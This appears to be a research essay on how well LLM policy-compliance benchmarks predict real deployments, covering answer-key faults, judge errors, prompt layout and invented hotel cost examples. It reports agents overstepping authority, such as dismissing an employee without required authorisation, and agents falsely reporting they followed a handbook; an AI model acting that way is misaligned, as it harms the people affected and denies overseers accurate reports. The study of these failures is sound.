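These scores don't show how often a model would get an ordinary tax or housing question wrong, because the team chose hard questions. Newer models may also do better. The scores depend heavily on the method. On baggage fees, o3 scored 90.8% when the prompt included example programs and 18.5% when it didn't. With 35 tasks, the 95% interval around the best tax score runs from about 29% to 60%.

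The immigration tasks come from real US appeal decisions, but Dou and colleagues balanced them so that half the appeals succeed, compared with 20.1% in the cases they sampled from. A model that rejected every appeal would be right half the time on the benchmark and about 80% of the time on the original mix of cases. GPT-5-mini extracted the facts from each written decision and people revised the results, so the model under test never had to find the facts in a messy file.

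DeonticBench gives the model the statute, which keeps the answer key valid when the law changes and separates reasoning about rules from remembering them. But this removes much of what the hotel's assistant would have to do with the deletion request. Nobody would tell the assistant that the GDPR applies or give it the article on erasure. It would have to notice the legal question, work out which country's law governs the booking, find the exceptions and then follow the law over an explicit instruction in its prompt. DeonticBench also includes no operator who wants a different answer.

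A good DeonticBench score is therefore weak evidence that a model would handle the deletion request lawfully. In *HireWatch*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour changed under the policy memo, which shows how large the gap can be. A poor score is also weak evidence that a model would fail, because forwarding a deletion request is much easier than calculating someone's tax.

Models often chose the wrong part of a statute even when they were given the statute. Dou and colleagues examined the housing tasks on which three OpenAI models failed in every attempt to write a program. Depending on the method, 93.5% or 96.8% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. An assistant that must find the rule itself has many more ways to make this mistake.

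In *ContextLens*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to address a separate problem, missing facts. In their method, a model answers questions about whether a law applies and what it requires, and identifies which relevant facts are known and unknown. They report that this significantly improved judgements of compliance with the GDPR and the EU AI Act on existing benchmarks. For the hotel, the unknown facts might include whether the guest still disputes the damage charge.

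### Two annotators in perfect agreement

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested their rule engine on 150 EU and Austrian cases. To create the answer key, two people independently chose approval, review or denial for each case, without seeing the engine's decisions or the team's provisional labels. They agreed on all 150 cases, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 1.

Perfect agreement shows that two people read these cases the same way, but both could have made the same mistake. They worked from the same simplified facts and summaries of the law, so an error in a summary could have misled both. The study required them to have documented familiarity with at least one relevant field. IT operations counted as well as data protection, so neither had to be a lawyer. The team states that the labels are not legal advice and don't establish an authoritative interpretation.

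The team's own labels differ from the annotators' in 30 of the 150 cases. In each, the team had chosen review and both annotators chose to let the action go ahead. The team treated the annotators as correct and concluded that its own labels had been too cautious. That may be right, but the choice of labels determines which system scores higher. The engine scored 80% and Gemma 4 31B scored 97.3% against the annotators' labels. The engine's 30 errors appear to be the same 30 cases, so it would have scored 100% against the team's labels, and Gemma about 78%.

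Lawyers agreed less often in *HireWatch*, where three licensed US attorneys checked each of the 50 questions that Nghiem and colleagues had classed as unlawful. All three agreed with the label on only 32. Many of the disagreements were about whether asking a question is a violation or only evidence of intent to discriminate. Perfect agreement on 150 cases may therefore mean that the cases avoid the points on which lawyers differ. A benchmark of such cases can show whether a model applies clear law correctly, but not how it handles the hotel's notes on room preferences, where the answer depends on whether the hotel still needs them.

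### Average error and the cost of a breach

Legal and intellectual-property matters take up only about 2% of the words in the collected vendor prompts, and for many operators the law probably makes little difference to how well a benchmark predicts their average error rate. An internal assistant that summarises meeting notes, for example, may rarely receive a request whose correct answer depends on a statute.

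But the share of text is a poor measure of the law's reach, because the law applies even where the prompt doesn't mention it. Averaging also gives a breach of the law the same weight as a badly formatted reply. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 conversations at the hotel raise a legal constraint, and the hotel is choosing between two models.

| Per 10,000 conversations | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
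| Ordinary errors | 300 | 400 |
| Legal breaches | 10 | 1 |
| All errors | 310 | 401 |
| Cost at $20 per ordinary error and $5,000 per breach | $56,000 | $13,000 |

Model V has the lower error rate, but Model W is cheaper if the average breach costs more than about $220. These figures are invented, and many real breaches cost nothing because nobody complains. No public study seems to have measured how often legal constraints determine the right answer in production, so an operator has to estimate both that frequency and the cost of a breach.

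Legal breaches can also cluster. If the hotel's retention rule is unlawful, a model that follows it faithfully will mishandle every similar deletion request, whereas a model that occasionally misreads a policy will make scattered mistakes. Operators that handle personal data, hiring or credit should therefore count breaches separately rather than rely on the average error rate alone. They should also have a lawyer read the prompt, since the models in *HireWatch* chose few unlawful questions until they were given a memo encouraging them to.

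## Prompt length, layout and the position of rules

The last four sections covered errors caused by the content of policies, such as exceptions, limits on authority and conflicts with the law. A model may also fail on a real prompt because of the prompt's form, meaning its length, the order of its rules or the message in which a rule arrives. Suppose the hotel's assistant is told to get guests to agree to the charge before it cancels a booking, but it repeatedly cancels without asking. If it makes the same mistake when the prompt contains only that rule, the prompt's length isn't the cause. If it obeys the rule on its own but not in a 6,000-word prompt, the hotel should shorten or rearrange the prompt. A benchmark with short prompts would miss this problem, however realistic its rules were.

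### Office tasks with long handbooks

In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in 30 configurations on 65 office tasks, each with a long company handbook that sets the rules. Domain experts adapted ten handbooks from real policies in finance, HR, insurance, logistics and medical billing. Every task has its own version of a handbook, with different names, limits or deadlines, so a model can't rely on having seen another version. All seven authors work for Surge AI, which offers to build similar training environments for customers and so has an interest in showing that models need them.

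The handbooks run from 20 to 124 pages, with a mean of 48 and a median of 37, though an earlier post by Surge AI gives an average of 43. The mean length is about 22,300 tokens, or roughly 17,000 words, which is three times the length of the average chat-assistant prompt in the leaked collections and a little shorter than the leaked Anthropic prompts.

The agent receives a short request, such as to handle the day's unread emails, and works through files, email, chat and a calendar, making about 30 tool calls on average. Programs then check the final state of the files and services against an average of 12.7 criteria. About 28% of the criteria prohibit actions, such as sending an extra email. Each configuration attempts each task four times, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

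| Configuration | Met every criterion | Missed at most one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, maximum reasoning | 36.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 23.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum reasoning | 21.9% | About 46% |
| GPT-5.5, default | 21.5% | About 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, default | 18.9% | About 41% |

Strict scoring accounts for part of the low pass rates. If the 12.7 criteria were independent and equally hard, Claude Fable 5 would have met each one about 92% of the time. This is probably an overestimate, because failures cluster. On the same assumptions, GPT-5.5 would have missed at most one criterion in about 57% of trials. It did so in only 32%, so it tended to miss several criteria in the trials it failed. Still, an operator whose requests usually involve one or two rules should expect far fewer failures than the first column suggests.

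The scoring rule also affects the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 at its default setting ranks behind GPT-5.5 under the strict rule, which allows no missed criteria, but well ahead of it when one miss is allowed. Panavas and colleagues defend the strict rule because the missed criterion is often a control, such as an approval step, and one missed approval can spoil otherwise correct work.

### Failures after the model had found the rule

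Panavas and colleagues read failed runs and found four recurring patterns. In one, the model follows an immediate request instead of a standing rule. In one example, a university's vice-president emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately, but the handbook requires written authorisation from one of two other people. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run the team examined. In one of these runs, it searched for the authorisation, found none and carried out the dismissal anyway.

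In other cases, the model made the required check and then acted against the result. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had approved a $7,500 expense, mistook the junior analyst who had incurred it for the finance controller, and cleared the expense. Models also skipped checks. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a laboratory result without opening the file. The result was one day too old under the handbook, and its date was in the file name.

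In nearly every failed run, the agent finished by confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook. An operator that relied on such reports would greatly underestimate its production error rate, and might wrongly conclude that a benchmark had exaggerated the problem.

Panavas and colleagues take these patterns as a sign that a handbook's influence "decays with distance" as a task goes on, but they didn't measure this. They don't report pass rates by handbook length, and they didn't repeat any task with a shorter handbook. Sorting the existing results by length wouldn't isolate its effect, because all six handbooks above 60,000 tokens belong to the same logistics company.

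The examples give only limited support for length as the cause. In the dismissal and expense cases, the model had found the relevant rule and begun to apply it, so a shorter document might not have helped. The dismissal case also involves delegated authority, which models can get wrong in short scenarios too. Always preferring the handbook over emails wouldn't be enough, because in some tasks an email from the handbook's author validly changes a rule.

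The tasks differ from a simple policy test in other ways too. The agents had 82 tools, cluttered inboxes and long sequences of actions. The paper's example system prompt also includes an instruction not to ask the user for more information, which may have discouraged the agent from stopping when it was unsure.

Other benchmarks separate some of these factors. In τ³-Bench, the best model still failed most tasks when it received exactly the documents it needed, so trouble finding the rules explained only some of its failures. In COPAL, request length did not explain the models' errors, but the requests were far shorter than a handbook.

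The handbooks were also files that the agent had to open, and the example system prompt has fewer than 60 words. The results therefore apply most directly to assistants that look up company documents. They are weaker evidence about how a model behaves when an operator puts 17,000 words of rules in the system prompt.

### The order of two conflicting lines

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, isolated the effect of layout. Their benchmark, WhoWins, has 1,080 short scenarios with mutually exclusive instructions, such as one to write field names in camelCase and another to use snake_case. The team kept the wording the same and changed only the order of the instructions, the message they appeared in, or the label naming their source. A program identified which instruction the reply had followed.

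The study tested 14 open-weight models from three families, all of which anyone can download and run. The Qwen models ran both with and without reasoning, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models always reason, making 26 configurations in total. The percentages below cover only "decided" replies, meaning those that followed one of the competing instructions.

| Result | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
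| First of two lines wins, both in the task's message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two lines wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| First of two lines wins, both in the system message | 64–76% | 77–89% | 67–71% |
| Operator's line, sent first in the system message, beats a later message | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

Across all the models, replies followed the first line in 72% to 95% of decided cases when both lines were in the same message as the task, and in 23% to 63% when each line had its own message. A benchmark that puts both instructions in one message therefore poorly predicts the behaviour of an assistant that receives one in its system prompt and the other in a later email. For most Qwen configurations, it would be wrong about which instruction the model follows.

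The third row is relevant to long prompts that contradict themselves, as Claude Code's did about its to-do list. If a hotel put its general refund rule near the top and an exception much lower down, a model with the same tendency might ignore the exception. But a clearly worded exception should be easier to follow than the lines in WhoWins, which contradict each other outright, with no word such as "unless" to show how they fit together.

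Counting only decided replies can also make a model look more obedient than it is. The gpt-oss models often took no action, most often because they asked for missing content. When Laddha and colleagues counted every usable reply, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator's line 51% of the time instead of 76%, and gpt-oss-20b followed it 35% of the time instead of 63%. An operator may find such a question safe or annoying, but asking it isn't the same as following the policy.

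Whichever instruction they followed, the models rarely mentioned the conflict. The team's keyword search found that at most 2.9% of decided replies in conflicts between two lines flagged the conflict or hedged about it. An operator reading conversation logs would therefore see an ordinary reply, and would notice that the model had dropped a rule only if they knew the prompt well.

The number of instructions seemed to matter less. Laddha and colleagues varied it from two to twelve and found no consistent effect across the three families. However, this test used only ten sets of instructions, and a long production prompt has many more than twelve rules.

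### The system message and its label

The operator's line may lose because it comes first, because of how the model treats system messages, or because of its label. To separate these, Laddha and colleagues sent the same operator policy, under the same label, either in the system message or in an ordinary user message. (For gpt-oss they used its developer message, which carries an operator's instructions.)

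In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models in all 26 configurations followed the policy less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. This is surprising because model developers intend system messages to carry more authority. One possible reason is that the models' chat formats also put tool descriptions in the system or developer message, which may draw attention away from the policy. The drop did not appear in tasks about output format, which offered no such tools. In those tasks, the gpt-oss models followed the policy more often when it was in the developer message, by 11 to 14 points.

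A test of formatting rules such as IFEval can therefore mislead an operator about how placement affects rules about actions. The effect of placement isn't a good reason to move policies into user messages, since anyone who can write to the assistant could then imitate them.

Position improved results more than role did. When the operator's message came after the competing one, the rate at which models followed it rose by 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 points on gpt-oss. Even then, only three of the ten Qwen 3 configurations followed the operator's policy in most conflicts. The same preference for later text also helps an attacker who hides an instruction in a document that the assistant reads. Qwen 3.5 can't use this layout, because its chat format rejects a system message that doesn't come first.

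### Bare instructions and realistic text

Most instructions in WhoWins are single lines, so Laddha and colleagues also tested 50 of the tool and file-writing scenarios twice, once with the instructions alone and once with them inside realistic text. In one scenario, the operator's prompt describes a literature-review assistant at a health-economics consultancy. The instruction on which search tool to use appears between paragraphs on protocols and confidentiality. The competing instruction, which names another tool, is in the middle of a document on the firm's procedures.

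The table gives the share of decided replies that followed the operator's line, sent first, for seven of the 14 models with reasoning on.

| Model | Bare | In realistic text |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.2% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7% | 26.9% |

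Both gpt-oss models followed the operator much less often in realistic text, while the Qwen models' rates rose in some cases and fell in others, so no single correction would turn the bare rates into realistic ones. Qwen3.5-122B's rate fell from 47.4% to 15.4% with reasoning off but barely changed with reasoning on.

The ranking held up somewhat better. Spearman's correlation between bare and realistic results is 0.71, calculated from the published rates for all 14 models with reasoning on. Much of that correlation comes from the two gpt-oss models, which rank highest in both versions. Without them it is 0.53, so the bare test separates the gpt-oss models from the rest but is a weak guide to choosing among the Qwen models.

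This is one of the more direct tests of whether results on bare instructions carry over to a fuller prompt, because the instructions and options stay the same. But it has only 50 scenarios, and the added text changes several things at once. The text buries both the operator's instruction and the competing one, and some passages mention other documents or approvals.

The operator prompts are also only about 200 words long, close to the length of the short prompts that Pan and colleagues found in many deployed systems. But the average leaked chat-assistant prompt is 28 times as long, and the leaked Anthropic prompts are about 100 times as long. The drop on gpt-oss might grow in a prompt of that size, or most of it might already appear at 200 words. HANDBOOK.md has documents of the right length but doesn't isolate the effect of length, so neither study can show which is true.

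### A generic prompt and the deployed one

Changing the instructions about how to answer can also change a score. *Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) describes a system built at PayPal that simulates how people will react to a product or policy change and recommends one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. On 11 cases with known outcomes, a version of Qwen3-32B that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) for this job scored 0% with a generic test prompt and 73% with the prompt used in the deployed system. The model, cases and scoring program were the same in both tests.

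Much of the difference came from the format of the answers. With the generic prompt, the models named actions outside the five allowed ones, such as "delay_release" and "rollback". The scoring program requires an exact match, so it would mark "delay_release" wrong even if the right answer was to delay. Khedar and colleagues explain that fine-tuning had tied the model's output format closely to the deployed prompt. Of the three models compared, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B scored lowest with the generic prompt and highest with the deployed one, so a company that tested only with the generic prompt would have rejected its best model.

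The size of the swing is uncertain because each score comes from only 11 cases. The 73% score represents eight correct answers, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 90%. For no correct answers, the upper limit is about 26%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the effect is probably large, but another set of cases could easily produce a swing of 40 or 90 points.

Operators can detect this problem by counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, as Khedar and colleagues did in their main test of 50 cases. A fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B got 6% right, and 35 of its answers were unreadable. Of the 15 readable answers, 20% were right, the rate expected from random guessing among five actions, so fixing the format would not have made the model useful.

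In a separate experiment on the 50 cases, the team added definitions of the five actions to the deployed prompt, along with an instruction that discouraged hedging.

| Model | Deployed prompt | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B | 62% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% |

Output format doesn't explain most of these gains. Without the definitions, the three commercial models chose "mitigate", a valid answer, in 33 to 36 of the 50 cases, although it was correct in only ten. They seem to have misunderstood the company's terms, much as a model might misread "tier-2 case" at the hotel. With the original prompt, the fine-tuned model significantly outperformed all three, but with the definitions there was no significant difference.

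Both experiments concern predictions about product changes, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often a model breaks a policy. The team also used Claude Opus 4.8 to help label the 50 cases, which may have favoured that model. The more general risk is that a benchmark's wrapper (the instructions about the task and answer format), rather than its policies, determines which model looks best.

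### Evidence on frontier models

The evidence on prompt form is thinner for the most capable commercial models than for open-weight ones. HANDBOOK.md shows that frontier models often fail on tasks with long policy documents, but it doesn't establish that length causes the failures. Augur shows that three commercial models gain a lot from defined terms, but its drop from 73% to 0% occurred in a fine-tuned open-weight model, and that comparison included no commercial models. In ManyIH-Bench, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower after a change of tag format, which is direct evidence that notation alone can affect strong models.

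The WhoWins results on order, message boundaries and system messages cover only open-weight models. They are a poor guide to hosted models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, because even open-weight models of similar size differ widely. When the operator's line conflicted with another, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator's line 76% of the time, but Qwen3.5-122B did so only 35% to 37% of the time. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to put developer messages above user messages, which may explain the gap, though the two models also use different chat formats. In all 26 configurations, models tended to follow the first of two contradictory lines in one message, so this finding is the most likely to extend to other models.

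## Errors in answer keys and automatic judges

A benchmark score can predict how often a model complies with a policy only if the answer key and any automatic judge's verdicts match what the policy requires. If they count compliant replies as wrong, a model that follows every rule will lose points, and another model can gain points by guessing which answer the researcher had in mind.

Suppose the fictional hotel's policy allows the assistant to offer either free breakfast or a late check-out when a room isn't ready on time. A researcher writes 100 test items, ten of them about late rooms. For all ten, the answer key accepts only the late check-out.

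| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of policy on the other 90 items | 2 | 6 |
| Late-room items where it offered breakfast | 10 | 0 |
| Errors according to the answer key | 12 | 6 |

Model X broke the policy a third as often as Model Y, but its error rate on the benchmark was twice as high. An operator who sees only the totals can't correct them without finding the ten wrongly scored items.

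*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) describes a similar example in SOP-Bench, a test based on industrial operating procedures. One procedure covers accounts suspected of faking web traffic. For medium-risk accounts, the default is suspension, but an investigator may choose a warning instead. The answer key has suspension for 50 of the 89 medium-risk cases and a warning for the other 39. A model that always applied the default could therefore score at most 80.5% on all 200 cases.

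### Answer keys that contradict the policy

Xiao and Cai audited nine public benchmarks, including DeonticBench, in which a model applies written rules to a case. They accept a single correct answer only if the policy, the question and the facts shown to the model determine it. Otherwise, they call the case underdetermined and don't assume that the opposite answer is right. A benchmark can then accept several answers or add a rule that settles the case, but adding a rule creates a new task, so models must be retested.

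One clear mistake was in the answer key for RuleArena Tax, which asks how much tax a person owes. The tax form requires replacing a negative subtotal with zero, but the program that produced the key skipped this step. In one case, the key listed a refund of $387 although the person owed $703. Adding the step changed 27 of the 300 answers.

A faulty scoring program can distort results more than a faulty answer key. LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, has 96 questions about tax amounts, and its scorer deleted decimal points before reading the answer. It therefore read $259,487.13 as about $26 million and marked it wrong. It also rejected every correct answer of zero. The scorer for ConditionalQA, a test of questions about policy documents, left missing answers out of the average, so models gained from failing to produce readable output.

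Xiao and Cai corrected these problems and rescored the same replies from three models.

| Test | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleArena Tax, original | 69.7% | 80.3% | 65.0% |
| RuleArena Tax, corrected | 74.7% | 87.0% | 73.3% |
| LegalBench tax amounts, original | 8.3% | 9.4% | 8.3% |
| LegalBench tax amounts, corrected | 94.8% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| ConditionalQA, original | 58.6% | 52.3% | 58.0% |
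| ConditionalQA, corrected | 58.6% | 47.9% | 47.2% |

The order of the models on RuleArena Tax stayed the same after correction. On the LegalBench questions, GPT-6 Luna fell from first to last, but only four answers separate the three models after the correction, so neither order is good evidence of which model is better. On ConditionalQA, Gemma fell from nearly level with the leader to more than 11 points behind.

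Wrong answers in a key can shift a score by at most the share of items affected, which is nine percentage points for RuleArena Tax. A fault in the scoring program can cause a larger shift because it can affect every item.

Some faults make scores too high. In one task from TheAgentCompany, a test of office work, the agent must tell three managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai submitted replies with the right totals but all three budget decisions reversed, and the official scorer gave them full marks. A scheduling task in WorkArena++ requires gaps of at most one hour, but its checker allows up to 24 hours. Operators who relied on scores from such tasks would underestimate how often the model makes errors.

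The audit doesn't give an overall share of faulty items. The team chose benchmarks whose materials it could inspect, checked only selected parts of some, and relied on language models for much of the reading, without experts in tax or law. Items it didn't flag may also be wrong. In DeonticBench, the team found faults in 20 of the 618 reference programs it screened, but it didn't establish that any published answer was wrong.

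### Ambiguity counted as error

An answer key can also list one defensible answer when the policy supports others. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, calls a gap in a policy a loophole if a competent agent could justify more than one action from the text. Under τ²-Bench's airline policy, the agent may give a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The policy doesn't make clear whether a customer who keeps the booking can receive one.

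The answer key for two tasks assumed that the customer could get a certificate without changing flights first. Three models made a total of 24 attempts at these tasks and passed once. In one failed attempt, GPT-5 decided that a change had to come first, so it changed the flights and then issued a certificate for exactly the amount in the key. The attempt failed because the key didn't include a flight change. Ambiguity about whether a change was required doesn't explain all 23 failures, since at least seven attempts ended early because of tool errors or missing data.

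Cao found 15 loopholes in the airline policy, and they affected seven of the 50 tasks. The table gives average success rates over four attempts per task.

| Model | Seven ambiguous tasks | Other 43 tasks | All 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% | 47.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 35.7% | 40.7% | 40.0% |

Removing the ambiguous tasks leaves the ranking unchanged but widens GPT-5's lead over Kimi from 12.5 to 16.2 points. This doesn't rule out the possibility that the seven tasks are simply harder. Cao argues that it does, because harder tasks would lower the strongest model's score least, but if every model fails a task, the model with the best record elsewhere shows the largest drop. The individual conversations are better evidence of ambiguity, because they show models choosing different readings of the same clause and failing as a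 result.

The retail policy has two loopholes, but they affected none of its 114 tasks because the shop's tools block the disputed actions. For example, the tools reject any further change once an agent has modified an order. Cao suggests that ambiguity affects scores only when the tools leave enforcement to the model, though two domains are too few to confirm this. If Cao is right, an operator whose booking system enforces its rules has less reason to worry about vague wording than one that relies on the model alone to enforce them.

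Sierra revised all seven tasks for τ³-Bench but left the policy unchanged. In both certificate tasks, the correct answer is now to issue no certificate, and the simulated customer refuses to change or cancel the booking. A model that read the clause strictly would therefore have failed these tasks in the previous edition and passed them in τ³-Bench by behaving the same way.

### Why the audits' counts differ

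Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, have language models rate each task from 1 to 10 on how well the expected behaviour fits the policy. The rating falls if the answer key includes an action that the policy doesn't support or leaves out a step that it requires. They developed the method mainly for tests that a model generates, and low-rated airline tasks of this kind had five recurring defects:

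- invented stages or actions
- failure to collect required information
- no confirmation before an action
- wrong handling of compensation
- forbidden actions

In one task, a customer wants to cancel a booking, but in the answer key the assistant first helps to modify it and asks for a payment method. A model that correctly went straight to the cancellation would not match the key.

The three audits do not share a measure of faulty items, and their results look very different even on the 50 airline tasks in the tau-bench family.

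| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cao | Tasks where the policy supports several actions and the key accepts one | 7 of 50 |
| Sierra, for τ³-Bench | Tasks with a substantive change of any kind | 29 of 50 |
| Koren and colleagues | Average fit between key and policy, from two judge models | 3.8 and 5.3 out of 10 |

Cao excludes answer keys that contradict the policy under every reading, the kind of mistake Xiao and Cai corrected in RuleArena Tax, so the seven tasks are not a full count of the doubtful ones. Sierra's 29 include repairs unrelated to ambiguity.

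Koren and colleagues rated the revised τ³-Bench tasks, whose keys usually record only the final outcome, such as whether the airline grants a cancellation. Their judges deducted points for every required step that a key omitted, even when the outcome was correct, so the low ratings don't mean that about half the keys are wrong. The ratings also agreed only moderately with those of one human annotator on 50 generated tasks. Kendall's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 like Spearman's, was between 0.32 and 0.67, depending on the judge and the measure.

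The same team also counted the rules in the airline policy that at least three tasks challenge. A task challenges a rule when the customer wants something the rule forbids. The share of such rules was 31% with one judge and 46% with the other. Even if every answer key is correct, a high score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the remaining rules, which are more than half of the total.

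### Score ceilings

Faulty keys limit the score that a compliant model can reach. LegalBench's reference answers would have scored 92 out of 96 on its original scorer. PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether models can tell if an agent's actions broke a policy, contains identical test items with opposite labels. Xiao and Cai calculate that any model that always gives the same answer to the same input must get at least 61 of the 11,545 test items wrong, so it can't score above 99.5%. On the older airline tasks in τ²-Bench, a model that handled all 43 unaffected tasks correctly would score 86%, and the rest of its score would depend on whether it read the policy as the researchers did.

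These limits matter most when models score close to them. Yano and colleagues measured 98.2% for GLM-5.2 on τ²-Bench's English telecom tasks, so another model could beat it by only about two tasks, and a single disputed key could account for half of that lead. Neither Cao nor Koren and colleagues checked the telecom keys. The test still separates some strong models, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 points lower. But two models at 98% and 99% are effectively tied, and scores this close to the ceiling can't show an operator which model would do better on a harder prompt.

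### Planted violations and the judges that miss them

When a benchmark uses a language model as the judge instead of an answer key, the judge's mistakes can make its scores wrong. *CompliBench* measures these mistakes with 318 simulated service conversations about airlines, healthcare and insurance. The researchers plant violations by altering some of the company's guidelines and having the simulated agent follow the altered version. They therefore know which turns break the original guidelines and can check a judge's verdict on each turn. The conversations average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations.

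| Judge | Violations found | Conversations with no mistake by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for this task | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The last column is strict because the judge must also name the guideline that applies to each turn. The published figures count a wrong guideline as a mistake, so they don't include a false-alarm rate for these judges. GPT-5 made some mistake on 7% to 8% of compliant turns, but in more than half of the mistakes the researchers reviewed, the error was picking the wrong guideline. It probably flagged far fewer than 7% of compliant turns as violations. Newer judges may do better on both counts.

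Whether these rates hold for real conversations depends on how closely the planted violations resemble natural ones, and *CompliBench* has no natural violations to compare them with. The planted ones should be harder to find, because the researchers kept an altered guideline only if a judge model missed the resulting violation. This filter may also have kept some replies that broke no rule, in which case judges would lose points for correctly passing them. A human expert who checked 100 of the filtering judge's verdicts disagreed with 16.

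The planted violations also come from a simulated agent faithfully following a wrong instruction, so its replies are coherent and fit the conversation. A deployed model may instead forget a step, give in to a persistent customer or claim to have done something it hasn't, and a judge may find these errors easier or harder to notice. The small Qwen judge was trained on conversations with planted violations, so part of its advantage over GPT-5 may come from recognising how the researchers' software writes them. COPAL's human audit is closer to production in this respect because the models made the errors themselves.

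### What a judge's mistakes do to the error rate

A judge that misses 30% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct replies, roughly as COPAL's did, can still report an error rate close to the true one. If 1,000 of 10,000 replies contain errors, the judge would catch 700 of them, miss 300, and wrongly flag 450 of the 9,000 correct replies. It would therefore report an error rate of 11.5%, when the true rate is 10%.

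The total is close to the true rate only because the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. At other true rates, the same judge's total can be quite far off.

| True error rate | Genuine errors found | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 21.0% | 3.5% | 24.5% |

This judge overstates true error rates below about 14% and understates those above it. Suppose a model errs on 30% of a hard benchmark and on 2% of the hotel's ordinary traffic. The true rates differ by a factor of 15, but the reported rates differ by a factor of about four, so the benchmark would seem to predict the model's error rate on the hotel's traffic much better than it does.

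A judge's mistakes don't change the rankings if they are equally common on every model's replies, because the reported error rate then rises with the true one. The rankings may change if one model's style causes extra mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10% of Model Y's correct replies, perhaps because Model Y declines requests so politely that the judge misclassifies its refusals as acceptances. If Model Y's true error rate were 8%, its reported rate would be 14.8%, and it would rank behind a model with a true rate of 10% and a reported rate of 11.5%.

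Judges also distort the reported mix of failures, because they miss some types more often than others. In the *CompliBench* conversations, GPT-5 overlooked missing actions, such as a failure to ask for a document, and accepted actions that only resembled the required one. In one case, the guideline required a transfer to a human agent or a claims workflow after a customer reported a damaged wheelchair. The assistant handled the claim itself, and GPT-5 judged this compliant. An operator that used such a judge to classify failures would probably underestimate how often its assistant skips a required step.

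## How to test whether a benchmark predicts behaviour on a given prompt

Suppose the fictional hotel chain wants to replace the model behind its guest assistant and needs to know whether a policy-following benchmark can guide the choice. The three candidates, Models J, K and L, made errors on 8%, 11% and 15% of the benchmark's 1,000 items. The hotel's production prompt is 6,000 words long. All the hotel's figures below are invented.

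### Writing down the prediction

The hotel should first write down what it wants the benchmark to predict and what result would count as a failure. For example, it might require the benchmark to come within three percentage points of each model's error rate, to pick the best model, or to identify the most common kind of error. If the hotel chooses the criterion after seeing the results, it can probably find one that the benchmark meets.

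Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, used a protocol of this kind to test whether models that find objects in drone images rank the same way on generated images as on real ones. Before comparing results, they fixed the model versions, instructions, output processing and main score. They allowed no tuning on the generated images, and they counted an unreadable answer as finding no objects instead of dropping the image. The hotel can adopt almost the same rules, and also fix each model's reasoning setting and the exact text of the prompt.

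The benchmark's forecast also needs a baseline for comparison. The simplest is to assume that the new model will make errors as often as the current one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used this baseline to check OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations with a candidate model. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. The replays beat the baseline for 11 of the 20 but weren't more accurate on average. They did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the baseline in 8 of 11 such cases. If the rate has hardly changed, a forecast close to the true rate is therefore little evidence that the benchmark predicts well.

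### Listing the prompt's features

Someone who knows the business should then read the production prompt and list what the benchmark may lack. The hotel's list includes exceptions to several rules, approvals that staff delegate to each other, in-house terms such as "tier-2 case", a retention rule that data-protection law sometimes overrides, and thousands of words on other matters.

The hotel should also compare the benchmark's requests with its traffic. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) offers measures for comparing real and synthetic conversations with agents that use tools. They cover validity (whether the reference answer accomplishes the task), fidelity (how closely the synthetic set resembles the real one) and diversity (how varied the synthetic set is). One fidelity measure compares how often each tool appears in each set.

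| Tool | Share of calls in traffic | Share of calls in benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a booking | 60% | 25% |
| Change a booking | 25% | 25% |
| Hand over to staff | 10% | 25% |
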